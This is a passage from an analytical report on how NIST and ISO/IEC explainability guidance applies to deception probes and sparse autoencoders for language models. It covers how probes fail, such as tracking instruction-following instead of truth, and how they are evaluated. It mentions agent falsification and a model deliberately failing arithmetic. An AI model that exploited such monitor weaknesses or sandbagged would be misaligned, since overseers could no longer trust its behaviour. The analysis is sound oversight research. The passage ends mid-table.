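In a deletion test, researchers remove the pixels that the explanation ranks as most important and measure how far the model's score falls. If the explanation is accurate, the score should fall quickly. But the score might fall only because a picture full of holes looks unlike anything in the training data. In a retraining test, researchers delete the pixels, retrain the system on the altered pictures and measure how much accuracy it has lost. In a randomisation test, researchers scramble some of the model's layers, or train it on random labels, and check whether the explanation changes. An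 explanation that looks the same for a trained model and a scrambled one cannot reflect much of what the model learned.

All three ideas also apply to probes. Deletion corresponds to amnesic probing, which removes the probe's direction. Boxo and colleagues did something close to a retraining test, although they retrained only the probe. They removed the direction it had found, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this many times. For randomisation, an operator could train the same probe on a model with random weights. Phillips and colleagues do not make these connections, choose among the tests, or suggest a passing result, but an expert could build a procedure from the work they cite.

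Phillips and colleagues report that, to their knowledge, little work existed on developing or evaluating knowledge limits, and they leave this principle out of their discussion of evaluation.

### The principles applied to a deception probe

A developer could attach a deception probe to a language model and send the probe's score to a regulator with each answer. One could then treat the model and probe together as the system, and the score as part of the system's explanation.

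A probe's score would probably meet the explanation principle, because it is evidence related to an output. Even an alarm without a score might meet it, since Phillips and colleagues accept sirens and flashing lights as forms of explanation, and Boxo and colleagues compare their probes to a car's "check engine" light. But a probe with an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance, would also meet the principle, because it sets no standard for the quality of the evidence.

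A regulator could easily mistake a score such as 0.93 for a 93% chance of deception. Under the meaningful principle, the developer would have to explain the score in a way the regulator understands, perhaps by reporting how many past alarms at that level were real. The principle does not specify how to check that the regulator has understood.

Research at NIST suggests that such checks are hard. *System Explanations* (Voorhees, 2021) reports a pilot study in which six judges rated how comprehensible explanations were, on a five-point scale from "Very Poor" to "Very Good". The explanations came from programs that decide whether one piece of text follows from another. The judges' agreement, measured by the intra-class correlation, was about 0.4, which means that roughly 40% of the variation in the ratings came from differences between the explanations and the rest came from the judges and from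 chance. More than half of the explanations received at least one rating on the poor side and one on the good side, and 32 explanations received every rating on the scale.

*Contradictions and Justifications* (Voorhees, 2008) probably describes the same exercise, since the task and the number of judges match. In one example, a program had to explain why "Muybridge had earlier developed an invention he called the Zoopraxiscope" implies that Muybridge invented the Zoopraxiscope. The six judges gave one program's explanation 3, 4, 4, 2, 1 and 2 out of 5 for understandability. Judges with mathematical training often preferred mathematical notation, and those with little training strongly disliked it. The judges had no way to calibrate scores from the programs' internal components, which are much like raw probe scores, and they penalised programs for showing them.

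The result may overstate the problem for regulators. The judges represented ordinary users and read explanations of inferences that most people find obvious, a task Voorhees considered too abstract to be a good evaluation. A regulator would have training and a definite decision to make. Still, Voorhees concluded in 2008 that quantitative evaluation of such explanations was premature. Phillips and colleagues cite the 2021 paper to support the point that people differ over what makes a good explanation, but they do not propose a rating procedure to deal with the disagreement.

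Explanation accuracy is the hardest of the four principles for a probe to meet. A high AUROC does not establish it, because a probe can flag the right answers for the wrong reason. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight existing linear probes for truth, lies or deception. They built three datasets in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In one, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, while the false answer, "[11]", follows it. A probe that tracks obedience will rate the false answer as more honest. In another dataset, the false answer is the more likely one, and in the third it matches what a character in the prompt believes. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of the three tests. A ninth, which the researchers trained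 on data that included conflicts between truth and instructions, passed all three.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why training data can leave the meaning of a score open. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and in all the training examples the model is supposed to give the true one. The labels for "true" and "the answer the model is supposed to give" are then identical, so training produces the same probe for both. In a deceptive context, where the model is supposed to give the false answer, each label is the reverse of the other:

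$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{true}} + \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}} = 1$$

When the prescribed answer contradicts the truth, a probe that scores 0.3 as a detector of truth scores 0.7 as a detector of the prescribed answer. If a developer reports that such a probe detects truth, an auditor applying the explanation accuracy principle has good reason to ask for evidence from deceptive contexts. The principle does not specify which conflicts to test or what score the probe needs.

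It also matters which model the activations come from. *AgentDecept* (2026) recorded Gemini agents at work, ran the recordings through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on GLM-4.7-Flash's activations. The probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979. The probe's outputs are useful evidence about what Gemini did, so they could meet the explanation principle. They don't reflect Gemini's internal process, because the probe read only GLM-4.7-Flash's activations. Whether they meet the explanation accuracy principle depends on what the developer says they explain.

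To meet the knowledge limits principle, the developer would have to state what the probe was built to detect and withhold its score in other cases. Natarajan and colleagues found that their best single probe for all kinds of deception improved AUROC by 0.032 on average, whereas picking the best probe for each kind after the fact improved it by 0.108. They advise organisations to define the threat they care about and match the probe to it. Under this principle, a developer should not use a probe built to detect deliberate lies to certify that a model never misleads people with true statements.

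The principle is less helpful on confidence. The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* caught 56.8% of the deceptive episodes at a false-alarm rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at 1%. An operator could call the confidence sufficient at either threshold.

A linear probe also scores every input, however strange. Suppose that, along the probe's direction, honest training texts fall around −1 and deceptive ones around +1, and that the probe multiplies the position by 3 before applying the sigmoid. A typical deceptive text scores 0.95. A text whose format is unlike anything in the training data could fall at +10 and score almost exactly 1. A confidence threshold would accept it, so the developer needs a separate check for unfamiliar inputs.

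### Objections to the draft

In its comments on NIST's draft, the Future of Life Institute (2020), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, called knowledge limits perhaps the most important of the four principles. It argued that a single score or probability is not enough to meet this principle, because one number mixes several kinds of uncertainty. For example, an input may be close to the boundary between two familiar classes, or it may belong to no familiar class. The institute suggested replacement text, which NIST did not adopt, and named relevant research fields, such as out-of-distribution detection.

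Google (2020) objected that the draft seemed to expect every system to explain every output. The draft did call for evidence or reasons "for all outputs", according to the text reproduced in ComplexDiscovery's *Content Assessment* (2020). Google argued that people may not care why an app recommended a film, and that an explanation faithful to all 175 billion weights of GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, would be incomprehensible. It suggested that outside analysis with methods such as TCAV could give valuable insight where a system cannot easily generate its own explanations, and that analysis after an incident could be more useful than building explanations into every product. A regulator might use a probe for similar analysis.

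The most technical requests came from Datta, Sen and Gopinath (2020) of Truera, a company that made software for analysing models. They wanted explanations to identify what causes a prediction, not just what correlates with it. They also asked NIST to cover a model's internal factors, its stability as data change, and its calibration. The requests about causes and calibration apply directly to probes.

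Others objected to how the draft treated interpretability. Rudin (2020), a computer scientist at Duke University, complained that the draft prioritised explaining opaque models over building models that people can understand from the start, and that it misstated Rudin's position. Clark (2020), of the company Monitaur, asked NIST to recognise interpretability (the mechanics of how a model reaches decisions) as a separate property. The table compares the main requests with the final report.

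| Request | From | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Accept that some systems need no explanation | Google | Accepted |
| Allow explanations of how a system works in general | Google | Accepted: "outputs and/or processes" |
| Count an AI agent's actions as outputs | Future of Life Institute | Accepted |
| Correct the account of Rudin's position | Rudin | Accepted, partly in Rudin's own words |
| Warn readers that LIME can mislead | Rudin | Partly: a section on attacks covers ways to fool it |
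| Recognise interpretability as a separate property | Clark | Named in the executive summary, with no principle of its own |
| Cover causal influence and calibration | Datta and colleagues | Not adopted as criteria |
| Explain why one score cannot establish knowledge limits | Future of Life Institute | Left out |
| State that matching human performance is not good enough | Future of Life Institute | Left out; human performance is still "a benchmark" |

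Most of the accepted requests made the principles broader or easier to apply, but one wording change made them stricter. The draft allowed a system to operate under its design conditions "or" when it was confident enough, while the final report requires both. A probe's high score on an unfamiliar kind of text therefore no longer justifies using the probe there. NIST largely left out the requests on causal influence, calibration and the weakness of single scores, which would have brought the report closer to an operating procedure.

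## What do NIST's other AI documents say about explainability?

A company that follows NIST on AI risk is more likely to use the AI Risk Management Framework than the four principles. NIST published the framework in January 2023 as AI 100-1. It is voluntary and applies to any kind of AI system. It divides AI risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), each with categories and subcategories. The framework lists "explainable and interpretable" as one characteristic of a trustworthy system, along with safety, security and several others, and covers it in subcategory MEASURE 2.9.

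### "How" and "why"

The framework defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms behind a system's operation, and interpretability as the meaning of its output in light of the system's purpose. *Measure*, a chapter of the framework's online Playbook, describes explainability more simply as how the system made a decision, and interpretability as why it made that decision and what the decision means to the user. If a bank's model refuses a loan, a list of the weights it gave to income and debts explains how it reached the decision, while telling the applicant that their debts are too high for a loan of that size explains why.

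The distinction comes from Broniatowski's *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (NISTIR 8367, 2021), which the Playbook lists among its references for MEASURE 2.9. Broniatowski argues that the two serve different needs. A developer needs an accurate description of a model's mechanism to improve it, while a user needs to relate the output to their own goals.

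Safety researchers call the study of a model's internal workings "mechanistic interpretability", but under NIST's definitions a probe or a sparse autoencoder contributes to explainability. Clark also used "interpretability" in the researchers' sense when commenting on the draft principles. If a customer's contract required "interpretability" as NIST defines it, a developer could comply by explaining in plain terms what the outputs mean, without examining the model's activations.

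### MEASURE 2.9 and the Playbook

MEASURE 2.9 describes an outcome in which the organisation has "explained, validated, and documented" its model and interprets the output in context. It doesn't specify a method or a minimum score. NIST suggests methods in the Playbook, which lists eleven actions for this subcategory.

NIST recommends using models that people can read directly, such as decision trees, where possible. Otherwise, it suggests explaining a system in several ways, including visualisations and feature importance (a ranking of the inputs by their influence). It also suggests testing the explanations for "fidelity, consistency, robustness, and interpretability", trying them out on users before deployment, and guarding against people who game the explanation process.

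None of the eleven actions mentions activations. The references include the original LIME and SHAP papers and a paper on fooling both methods, but not the TCAV paper by Kim and colleagues.

Some of the actions would still be useful to someone running a probe. A probe is a small model, so an operator could follow NIST's documentation advice and record the probe's training data, evaluation data and decision threshold. That record would be relevant to items 2 and 6 of the checklist but wouldn't satisfy either, because the operator could record any threshold. NIST also suggests testing for changes in models over time, which corresponds to item 9. But it doesn't specify what to measure or give a measure of "consistency", and Shire and Kim found that a new AUROC measurement may miss a failed threshold.

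Other parts of the chapter give more useful advice. Under MEASURE 1.1, NIST suggests that organisations define acceptable limits for performance, document why they chose their metrics, and "include considered but unused metrics". An operator who followed the last suggestion and calculated three measures of agreement between autoencoders would have to document all three, not only the highest. Under MEASURE 1.2, NIST suggests checking whether measurements made in one context hold in another. This matters for deception probes because their scores vary widely between kinds of deception.

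However, the Playbook's suggestions are optional. NIST describes it as "neither a checklist nor set of steps", and organisations may borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as they like. A developer could therefore skip every action relevant to its probe and still truthfully report that it used the Playbook.

### Does the Generative AI Profile reach activations?

In July 2024 NIST published the final version of its Generative AI Profile, AI 600-1, which adapts the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. NIST (2025) describes it as a set of proposed actions that organisations can fit to their own goals and priorities. The profile's entry for MEASURE 2.9 is more specific than the Playbook's, listing analysis of embeddings, counterfactual prompts, gradient-based attributions, compressed or surrogate models, and occlusion (removing words to see how the answer changes).

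Occlusion and counterfactual prompts need only the model's outputs. Outputs can also be enough to train a surrogate, which is a simpler model that imitates the original.

Gradient-based attribution needs the weights. In one common version, the operator takes the list of numbers $e_i$ that represents token $i$ at the model's input, calculates how strongly the output score $y$ responds to each of those numbers, and combines the two:

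$$A_i = \nabla_{e_i}\, y \cdot e_i$$

If the token's numbers are (2, 1) and the gradient is (0.5, −0.2), the attribution is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The calculation runs backwards through every layer but only produces a score for each token of the prompt, so the operator learns which words mattered but not what the model represented in the layers between input and output. TCAV's gradient stops at a middle layer instead.

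Analysis of embeddings comes closest to a probe. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a token or a longer text, and the $e_i$ above are embeddings. At the input, the embedding of the word "no" is the same in an honest answer as in a lie, so a deception probe would detect nothing there. But people also use "embedding" for a representation from a later layer, which is an activation. In this broader sense, running a deception probe or a sparse autoencoder counts as analysing embeddings.

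So the Profile arguably permits both tools. Like the four principles in their mention of TCAV, it names a technique but doesn't specify a layer, a kind of control data or an error rate for the operator to use.

### A framework under revision

In August 2026 NIST still listed its revision of the framework as in progress, and it will update the Playbook afterwards. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. None of these topics bears on MEASURE 2.9, so the Action Plan gives no reason to expect the text on explainability to become stricter or weaker.

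### What has NIST issued since 2025?

Most of NIST's recent work on language models comes from a centre that began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In 2026 an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across federal agencies, as Dinner (2026) reported in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

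NIST has also changed its document numbers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a draft on attacks and defences, is numbered SP 2400-102 and continues the AI 100-2 series, which NIST now calls "historical". Someone searching under the old "AI" numbers could miss it.

| Document | Date and status | Subject | Access to weights or activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 800-1 | January 2025, second public draft | Managing the misuse of powerful models | Treats weights mainly as something to protect from theft |
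| AI 700-2 | November 2025, final report | Pilot evaluation of AI applications | Concerns how the applications behave |
| AI 800-2 | 30 January 2026, initial public draft | Automated benchmarks for language models and agents | Outputs only |
| AI 800-3 | 17 February 2026, final | Statistics for benchmark results | Outputs only |
| AI 800-4 | Early 2026, final report | Monitoring of systems after deployment | A survey of practices and challenges, with no procedure for either |
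| AI 200-2 | August 2026, initial public draft | Designing one's own evaluations | Depends on the tests an organisation designs |
| SP 2400-102 | 9 November 2026, initial public draft | Terms for attacks and defences | A taxonomy, with no procedure for reading activations |
| SP 2400-801 | 24 November 2026, initial public draft | Measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks | The quantity of interest is people's performance |

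AI 800-1 has been in draft the longest. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), the web page for the centre's guidance, gave 15 March 2025 as the deadline for comments on the second draft. NIST does not appear to have published a final version since.

AI 700-2 describes ARIA, a pilot that NIST ran on seven applications from five organisations. NIST (2025) then combined different kinds of results in "measurement trees", which show how individual findings feed into an overall score. A probe's error rate could conceivably be a branch of such a tree, but the pilot studied how applications affect the people who use them.

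AI 200-2 is more open-ended. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), it sets out a four-stage method for building custom assessments, which NIST calls "TEVV-Athlons" after test, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST (2026) took comments on it until 6 October. An organisation could presumably include a probe in its own TEVV-Athlon, but it would have to supply the operating procedure itself.

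NIST's newest draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), has a narrower subject and is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Uplift is the difference an AI system makes to what people can do, compared with, say, an internet search. An evaluator can measure uplift by comparing two groups of people, without access to the model's internals.

In April 2026, NIST also listed research on how to measure and evaluate AI agents among its projects (NIST, 2026). *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), a voluntary document from October, recommends that developers monitor agents during training and evaluation and that they validate the monitors.

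Lack of access does not fully explain the focus on outputs. NIST says the centre's evaluators have tested open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Anyone with enough computing power can record such a model's activations, but NIST's published guidance gives no steps for using them.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the government had finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it. The framework may contain more on explainability, but outsiders cannot check.

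### How detailed can a NIST procedure be?

NIST's AI 800-2, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, gives the best indication. The draft sets out what the centre calls preliminary best practices for technical staff who evaluate AI systems. It covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. At least three of the choices it has evaluators settle have counterparts for a probe.

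The evaluator first has to define what the evaluation measures, which NIST calls the construct. "Ability to answer graduate-level science questions" is a construct, and "intelligence" would be too vague. For a probe, the construct is the property in item 2 of the checklist, such as statements the model believes to be false.

According to ExecutiveGov, a news site on US government contracting, the evaluator should also state whether the benchmark measures the construct directly or uses a proxy. A probe trained on lies the model was instructed to tell is a proxy if the regulator cares about lies it tells without instruction. If the developer had to declare this, the regulator would have a reason to ask for tests on uninstructed lies.

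The third thing is the protocol, which *Best Practice* (2026) describes most clearly. Nine countries and the European Union developed that document through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, building on NIST's draft. A protocol covers which test items to include, how to format the prompts, how to query the model and how to score its outputs. For a probe, these choices are the test texts, any added question, the tokens to read, and the rule that turns their scores into an alarm. For agents, The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) lists further settings in the draft, including limits on tokens, time and cost.

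The network also asks evaluators to document every change they make to a protocol, with the reason and the effect on the results, in guidance the Australian government published on 24 July 2026. For a probe, this record would show if an operator had tried every layer and reported only the best. It would not prevent the search, so item 3 has the operator choose the layer before seeing the test results.

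The network also recommends comparing software-assigned grades with human judgements on a representative sample, but this practice is harder to transfer to probes. People can usually agree on whether a model answered a science question correctly, but they can't reliably tell from a transcript what the model believed. A probe's operator therefore needs test cases in which the experimenter already knows the answer, such as a model trained to hide a particular goal.

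AI 800-2 leaves most of the values to the evaluator, so it does not meet the checklist's standard even for benchmarks. Two evaluators may define the same construct and still choose different questions. But it shows that NIST can write guidance for the person running the test, in much more detail than the four principles. The centre also expects to write voluntary guidelines for other types of evaluation.

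NIST has gone further on uncertainty. In AI 800-3, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, analyse the answers of 22 language models, which they reached through the developers' interfaces, without access to the weights. NIST names the three benchmarks as GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The method is a generalised linear mixed model. In a simple version, the chance $p_{mi}$ that model $m$ answers question $i$ correctly depends on the model's ability $\theta_m$ and the easiness of the question $u_i$:

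$$\log\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}} = \theta_m + u_i, \qquad u_i \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$$

The second part treats the questions as a random sample from a larger set that the evaluator could have used. Suppose a model gets the same 50 of 100 questions right in each of ten runs. If an evaluator counts these as 1,000 independent answers, the standard error of the 50% score is 1.6 percentage points. But the runs cover only 100 different questions, so the standard error for performance on the larger set is 5 points.

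The same mistake is easy to make with a probe's control data. Suppose an operator writes 20 templates and generates 50 ordinary texts from each, and the probe flags either all the texts from a template or none of them. If it flags 1% of all possible templates, the chance that the test shows no false alarms is $0.99^{20}$, or about 82%. The operator could then report zero false alarms in 1,000 texts even though the probe's true false-alarm rate is 1%. Item 7 of the checklist calls for error rates with their uncertainty, and a NIST procedure for probes could use the statistical methods in AI 800-3 to calculate them.

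## What does ISO/IEC TS 6254 specify?

ISO/IEC published TS 6254 on 5 September 2025. NIST's guidance is free, but ISO/IEC sell theirs, and the free samples end early in the sixth of nine clauses. The samples contain the introduction, the scope, all 30 definitions, a short overview and the first part of a clause on what different people want from an explanation. For the remaining clauses and the three annexes, only headings, page numbers and a few remarks in the overview are public. Readers who haven't bought the document can therefore check the exact wording of the definitions but have to infer what the catalogue of methods contains.

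### Can anyone conform to it?

In its introduction, TS 6254 offers "practical guidance" to people who have to meet regulatory requirements, and a "non-exhaustive taxonomy and list of approaches" they can use to meet them. A method missing from the list is therefore not ruled out. A regulator also learns little from a method's inclusion. If a developer says that its deception probe uses an approach described in TS 6254, the regulator knows the category of method but not the layer, the control data or the false-alarm rate.

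The public part of the numbered clauses contains neither "shall" nor "should", so it sets no requirements for an organisation to conform to. The only "shall" in the public text is in the foreword, where ISO/IEC decline responsibility for identifying patents.

The overview is the best public evidence of what the paid clauses contain. In a sentence evidently missing a few words, ISO/IEC describe clause 7 as guidance on the process, clause 8 as a taxonomy of properties for assessing needs, and clause 9 as a "landscape of methods". They label all three annexes "informative", so nobody has to follow them to claim conformity. Clause 7 could still contain a requirement, marked by the word "shall", and a requirement about testing explanations would matter. But a document of this kind is unlikely to set a limit on a probe's false alarms.

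TS 6254 doesn't oblige anyone to use a test method from another standard. Any document that readers must follow has to be listed as a normative reference, and TS 6254 lists only ISO/IEC 22989:2022, which covers AI concepts and terminology and supplies the stages of an AI system's life cycle and the roles of the people involved. Any compulsory test would therefore have to be written out in TS 6254 itself.

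National bodies have adopted the specification without adding requirements. INCITS (2026), the American committee for information technology standards, issued the text as an "Identical National Adoption" and registered it with ANSI as a technical specification. Danish Standards' *DS/ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025* (2025) is also identical and has the status "DS-information". DIN, the German standards body, lists ISO/IEC (2025) as a "Pre-standard".

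iTeh, which resells ISO/IEC documents, displays a "Get Certified" panel with listings for certification bodies on its page for TS 6254, but the specification's public text contains no requirements for a certifier to check. BSI's *Global guidance set to drive trust and transparency in AI decision-making* (2025) calls the specification "a vital framework", but also describes it as guidance that complements ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard. The certified companies that BSI mentions, such as KPMG Australia, hold certificates for ISO/IEC 42001.

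### Reasons, rationales and justifications

ISO/IEC define explainability as the property of an AI system that lets a given human audience understand the reasons for its behaviour. They note that some people call this "interpretability", and they do not distinguish between the two words. NIST's distinction between how a system reached a decision and why therefore has no counterpart in TS 6254. The title of an earlier committee draft mentioned only explainability, but the published title has both words. A contract that requires "interpretability" should specify whose definition applies.

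The concept of explainability in ISO/IEC TS 6254 is broad enough to include work with a probe. It covers some methods of analysis and visualisation as well as explanations that a system gives of itself. It excludes AI literacy. It also excludes transparency, which ISO/IEC use to mean communicating appropriate information about a system, such as its data sources and limitations, to the people concerned.

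TS 6254 uses the word "reasons" to cover both rationales and justifications. A rationale is the information a decision was based on, and it identifies causes that affected the system's choice. A justification is information that would be sufficient to choose that decision, "without assumption" about what actually affected the choice. An explanation expresses either one in a way humans can understand.

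Suppose a bank's system refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode, but the applicant's debts are high enough to justify refusal on their own under the bank's rules. "Your debts are too high" is then a justification, and so an explanation in ISO/IEC's sense, even though the system never used the debts. As an account of why the system refused, it would fail the explanation accuracy principle of Phillips and colleagues.

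The broader definition has some merit, because someone who wants to know whether a refusal was defensible may need only a justification. But one objective listed in the overview is to ensure that a system made a decision "for the right reasons", and a justification cannot establish that. A regulator who receives an explanation under TS 6254 should therefore ask whether it is only a justification.

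On a strict reading, an alarm from a deception probe is neither a rationale nor a justification. A score of 0.93 is evidence that the activations contain something associated with deception. A rationale would have to identify a cause of the answer, and a probe can find information that the model never uses. The score also falls short of a justification, because knowing that the model intends to deceive would not be enough to work out which answer it gave. ISO/IEC use "output" for any data a system returns, including extra information sent with a decision. A developer could therefore include the probe's score in the output without explaining anything.

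If the operator removes the probe's direction from the activations and the answer changes, the probe's finding starts to look like a rationale. Similarly, a list of a sparse autoencoder's active latents only describes the model's state until someone shows that one of them affected the answer. An auditor can therefore use the definitions to argue for item 8 of the checklist, the causal check, but the definitions don't specify which test to use or how large the effect has to be.

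### Closed boxes and opaque boxes

People use "black box" both for a system whose internals they cannot access and for one they cannot understand. ISO/IEC give these meanings separate names. A closed box is a system or model from which a program can obtain only the outputs. An opaque box lacks intrinsic interpretability, meaning that its structure or content does not contain its decision process in an intelligible form. The final draft of March 2025 tags the first term "access" and the second "explainability" (ISO/IEC, 2025).

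An open-weight language model is opaque but not closed. Outsiders can record its activations, but ISO/IEC note that a structure of millions of parameters is not usually intelligible, and language models often have billions. Probes and sparse autoencoders are useful here because they use the activations to help explain a model that people can't understand by inspecting its parameters. By contrast, a small decision tree that a bank keeps behind an interface is closed to its customers but easy to understand for anyone who can see it.

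ISO/IEC define closedness as a property of the system, regardless of who is examining it. But the same commercial model may be closed to an outside evaluator and open to the company that trained it. A regulator can use this vocabulary to describe the problem behind item 1 of the checklist, access to activations, but the definition gives no one a right to that access.

### What a feature is

TS 6254 defines a feature as a "measurable property of an object or event with respect to a set of characteristics", a definition taken from an earlier standard, ISO/IEC 23053. Features describe the object or event in machine-readable form, and the algorithm has access only to that description. For a loan model, the applicant's income is a feature.

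Interpretability researchers often call a latent a "feature", but it differs from an input feature such as income. Income describes the applicant and exists before the model runs, whereas a latent's activation describes the model's internal state while it processes the application. Another autoencoder trained on the same model might have no matching latent.

ISO/IEC's definition of a "feature-based explanation" refers to input features. This makes it hard to argue that a latent counts as a feature because it measures a property of an event, namely the model's processing of a text. ISO/IEC add that an input feature need not match what the user typed in, since several layers of processing can come first. For example, a bank might turn income and debts into a single ratio. But the model still receives that ratio as input, while a latent comes from a layer inside the model.

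The difference could cause trouble in a contract or an audit. If a customer orders a "feature-based explanation" as ISO/IEC define it, a developer can supply SHAP values for each input. A list of sparse autoencoder latents would not meet the order, even if the developer calls them features and they reveal more about how the model works. An auditor who knows only the ISO/IEC term might also read "the model has a deception feature" as a statement about the input data.

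### Behavioural accuracy and simulatability

TS 6254 includes a definition that sounds like a quality test for explanations. Behavioural accuracy is the "adequacy" between the outcomes to which an explanation leads and the decisions that the system actually makes. ISO/IEC use "outcome" for a candidate decision, one of the options among which the system chooses. The definition has no formula and no minimum value. One simple way to measure it would be the share of cases in which the two agree:

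$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[e(x_i) = f(x_i)\right]$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the system's decision on case $i$, $e(x_i)$ is the decision someone would expect from the explanation, and the bracket equals 1 if the two decisions match and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the explanation of a loan model is that it refuses anyone whose debts exceed half their income. In 96 of 100 test applications, this rule gives the same result as the model, so $B$ is 0.96. But if the applicants with high debts mostly live in a few areas, the model could produce these results by using postcodes and ignoring debts. An explanation can therefore score well on this measure while being wrong about the model's internal computation. Von Klinski and colleagues found a similar weakness in eight existing probes.

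Comparing an explanation with a system's decisions is practical because the decisions are on record and an outsider can make the comparison without seeing inside the system. The true internal reason for a decision is seldom known. A careful tester could also choose applications in which debts and postcode would lead to opposite decisions, and the false explanation would then match the system's decisions poorly. The definition allows such a test but doesn't require it.

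ISO/IEC TS 6254 distinguishes a system's internal computation from its behaviour. It defines the "decision process" as the steps and criteria by which a system analyses an input and chooses a decision, and behaviour as any observable effect of that process. Its examples of behaviour are decisions, preferences among outcomes, and patterns across many decisions. By this definition, two language models that both answer "Paris", one with a probability of 0.99 and the other with 0.55, behave differently. None of the specification's examples is a recorded activation, though an engineer could perhaps argue that this is an observable effect too. In the definition of the decision process, the cross-reference for "outcomes" mistakenly points to the entry for "output".

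Researchers rarely report behavioural accuracy for probes or sparse autoencoders. The figures they usually report are based on different comparisons, so a developer could not substitute one for another.

| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Behavioural accuracy (ISO/IEC) | The decisions an explanation leads one to expect, and the system's actual decisions |
| Explanation accuracy (NIST) | The explanation, and the real reason for the output or the system's actual process |
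| AUROC of a probe | The probe's scores, and labels that researchers gave the texts |
| Label score of a latent | The texts a label predicts will activate the latent, and the texts that do |
| Reconstruction error of an autoencoder | The rebuilt activation, and the original one |

Behavioural accuracy is hard to apply to a deception probe because the probe's output is not one of the model's candidate answers. An evaluator could adapt the test to a narrower claim. If a developer claims that a model deliberately fails arithmetic questions whenever a certain latent is active, the evaluator could use the claim to predict which questions the model will get right and wrong, then count the correct predictions. A high count would support the claim about behaviour, but it would not show that the latent caused the failures.

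Simulatability, the other quality term, is people's ability to process the information they receive and apply the criteria in their heads to obtain the output. A person can do this with a decision tree that has three branches. A linear probe uses simple arithmetic, but on a very long list of numbers, and working through it would give a person the probe's score, not the language model's answer. A sparse autoencoder with $K$ set to 32 has only 32 active latents per token, which is few enough to read through, but their labels wouldn't let anyone work out the model's next word.

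ISO/IEC's drafting rules allow a document to define only terms that it uses. The defined terms "behavioural accuracy" and "simulatability" do not appear in the overview or the public part of clause 6, so the later clauses presumably use them. They may well serve as criteria for judging an explanation. If ISO/IEC set a minimum for behavioural accuracy, it would apply to what an explanation predicts about decisions and would not specify a probe's layer or control data.

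### Comprehension before faithfulness

Clause 6 covers the objectives of ten kinds of stakeholder, including developers, data providers, auditors, the people a system affects, and public authorities. ISO/IEC argue that the value of an explanation depends on who receives it and what they can do with it. An explanation of a system's inner workings is useful to a developer, who can change the system, but an end user who wants to do something about a decision may find it incomprehensible.

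They add that an explanation for the end user can pick out inputs that the person controls, and so put the person's understanding and control ahead of "faithfulness to the inner-workings of the system". If postcode, age and debts all counted against a loan applicant, the bank might mention only the debts, because the applicant can pay those off. That explanation is useful and may well be accurate, but it omits two of the three factors.

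The passage concerns only an end user who wants to address a decision, and the paragraph before it recommends nearly the opposite for developers. The passage also uses "can", which expresses a possibility in ISO/IEC's drafting rules, rather than "may", which gives permission. Strictly, then, ISO/IEC observe that explanations can trade faithfulness for comprehension, but don't authorise anyone to do so. The public text doesn't forbid the trade either, or require the person who writes the explanation to disclose it.

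It is unclear which treatment a regulator should expect. A regulator is not an engineer on the project and may prefer a readable summary. But a regulator who has to decide whether it is good evidence of honesty when a probe flags nothing needs an account that is faithful to the model's internals, as a developer does. Clause 6 has a subclause on regulators, but the sample ends before it. The contents list puts its heading on page 8, along with those for evaluators, auditors and five other roles, and the next heading is on page 9, so the subclause can't contain much detail.

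The part on AI users is public. It describes a judge who must decide whether to use an automated bail assessment at all, and who later wants to know how far to trust the risk score in a particular case. For the first decision, the judge needs evidence about the tool's general performance, such as error rates on many past cases. The second requires evidence about the individual score, including whether the defendant resembles the people in the data. A regulator who receives a probe result has to make the same two decisions. The scenario describes the need well, but the published part of the clause doesn't specify an error rate or a test for unfamiliar cases.

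### Where would a probe or a sparse autoencoder fit?

The rest of TS 6254 covers the life cycle of an AI system, from inception through development, validation and deployment to retirement (Clause 7), and then methods. In the headings for three of these stages, ISO/IEC separate the "explainability component" from explainability's contribution to the stage. If a developer attaches a deception probe to a model, the probe could be the explainability component. Measuring the probe's false alarms would then come under 7.4.2, on evaluating the component, and using the probe to look for deception under 7.4.3, on explainability's contribution to evaluation. A regulator needs the false-alarm measurements to interpret the probe's results.

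Clause 8 sorts explanations by properties such as the audience's expertise and the explanation's scope, depth and form. Judging by the headings, a probe's score would be "numeric" and a latent's label "textual". Clause 9 catalogues methods in about 25 pages, with separate parts for empirical analysis, post hoc methods, models with inherently interpretable components, methods that depend on a system's architecture or task, and explanations of data.

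The table lists the headings that seem most relevant to probes and sparse autoencoders. The page numbers come from the contents list and indicate how much space each subject gets. The third column is inference.

| Clause and heading | Pages | Likely bearing on a probe or sparse autoencoder | Checklist items |
|---|---|---|---|
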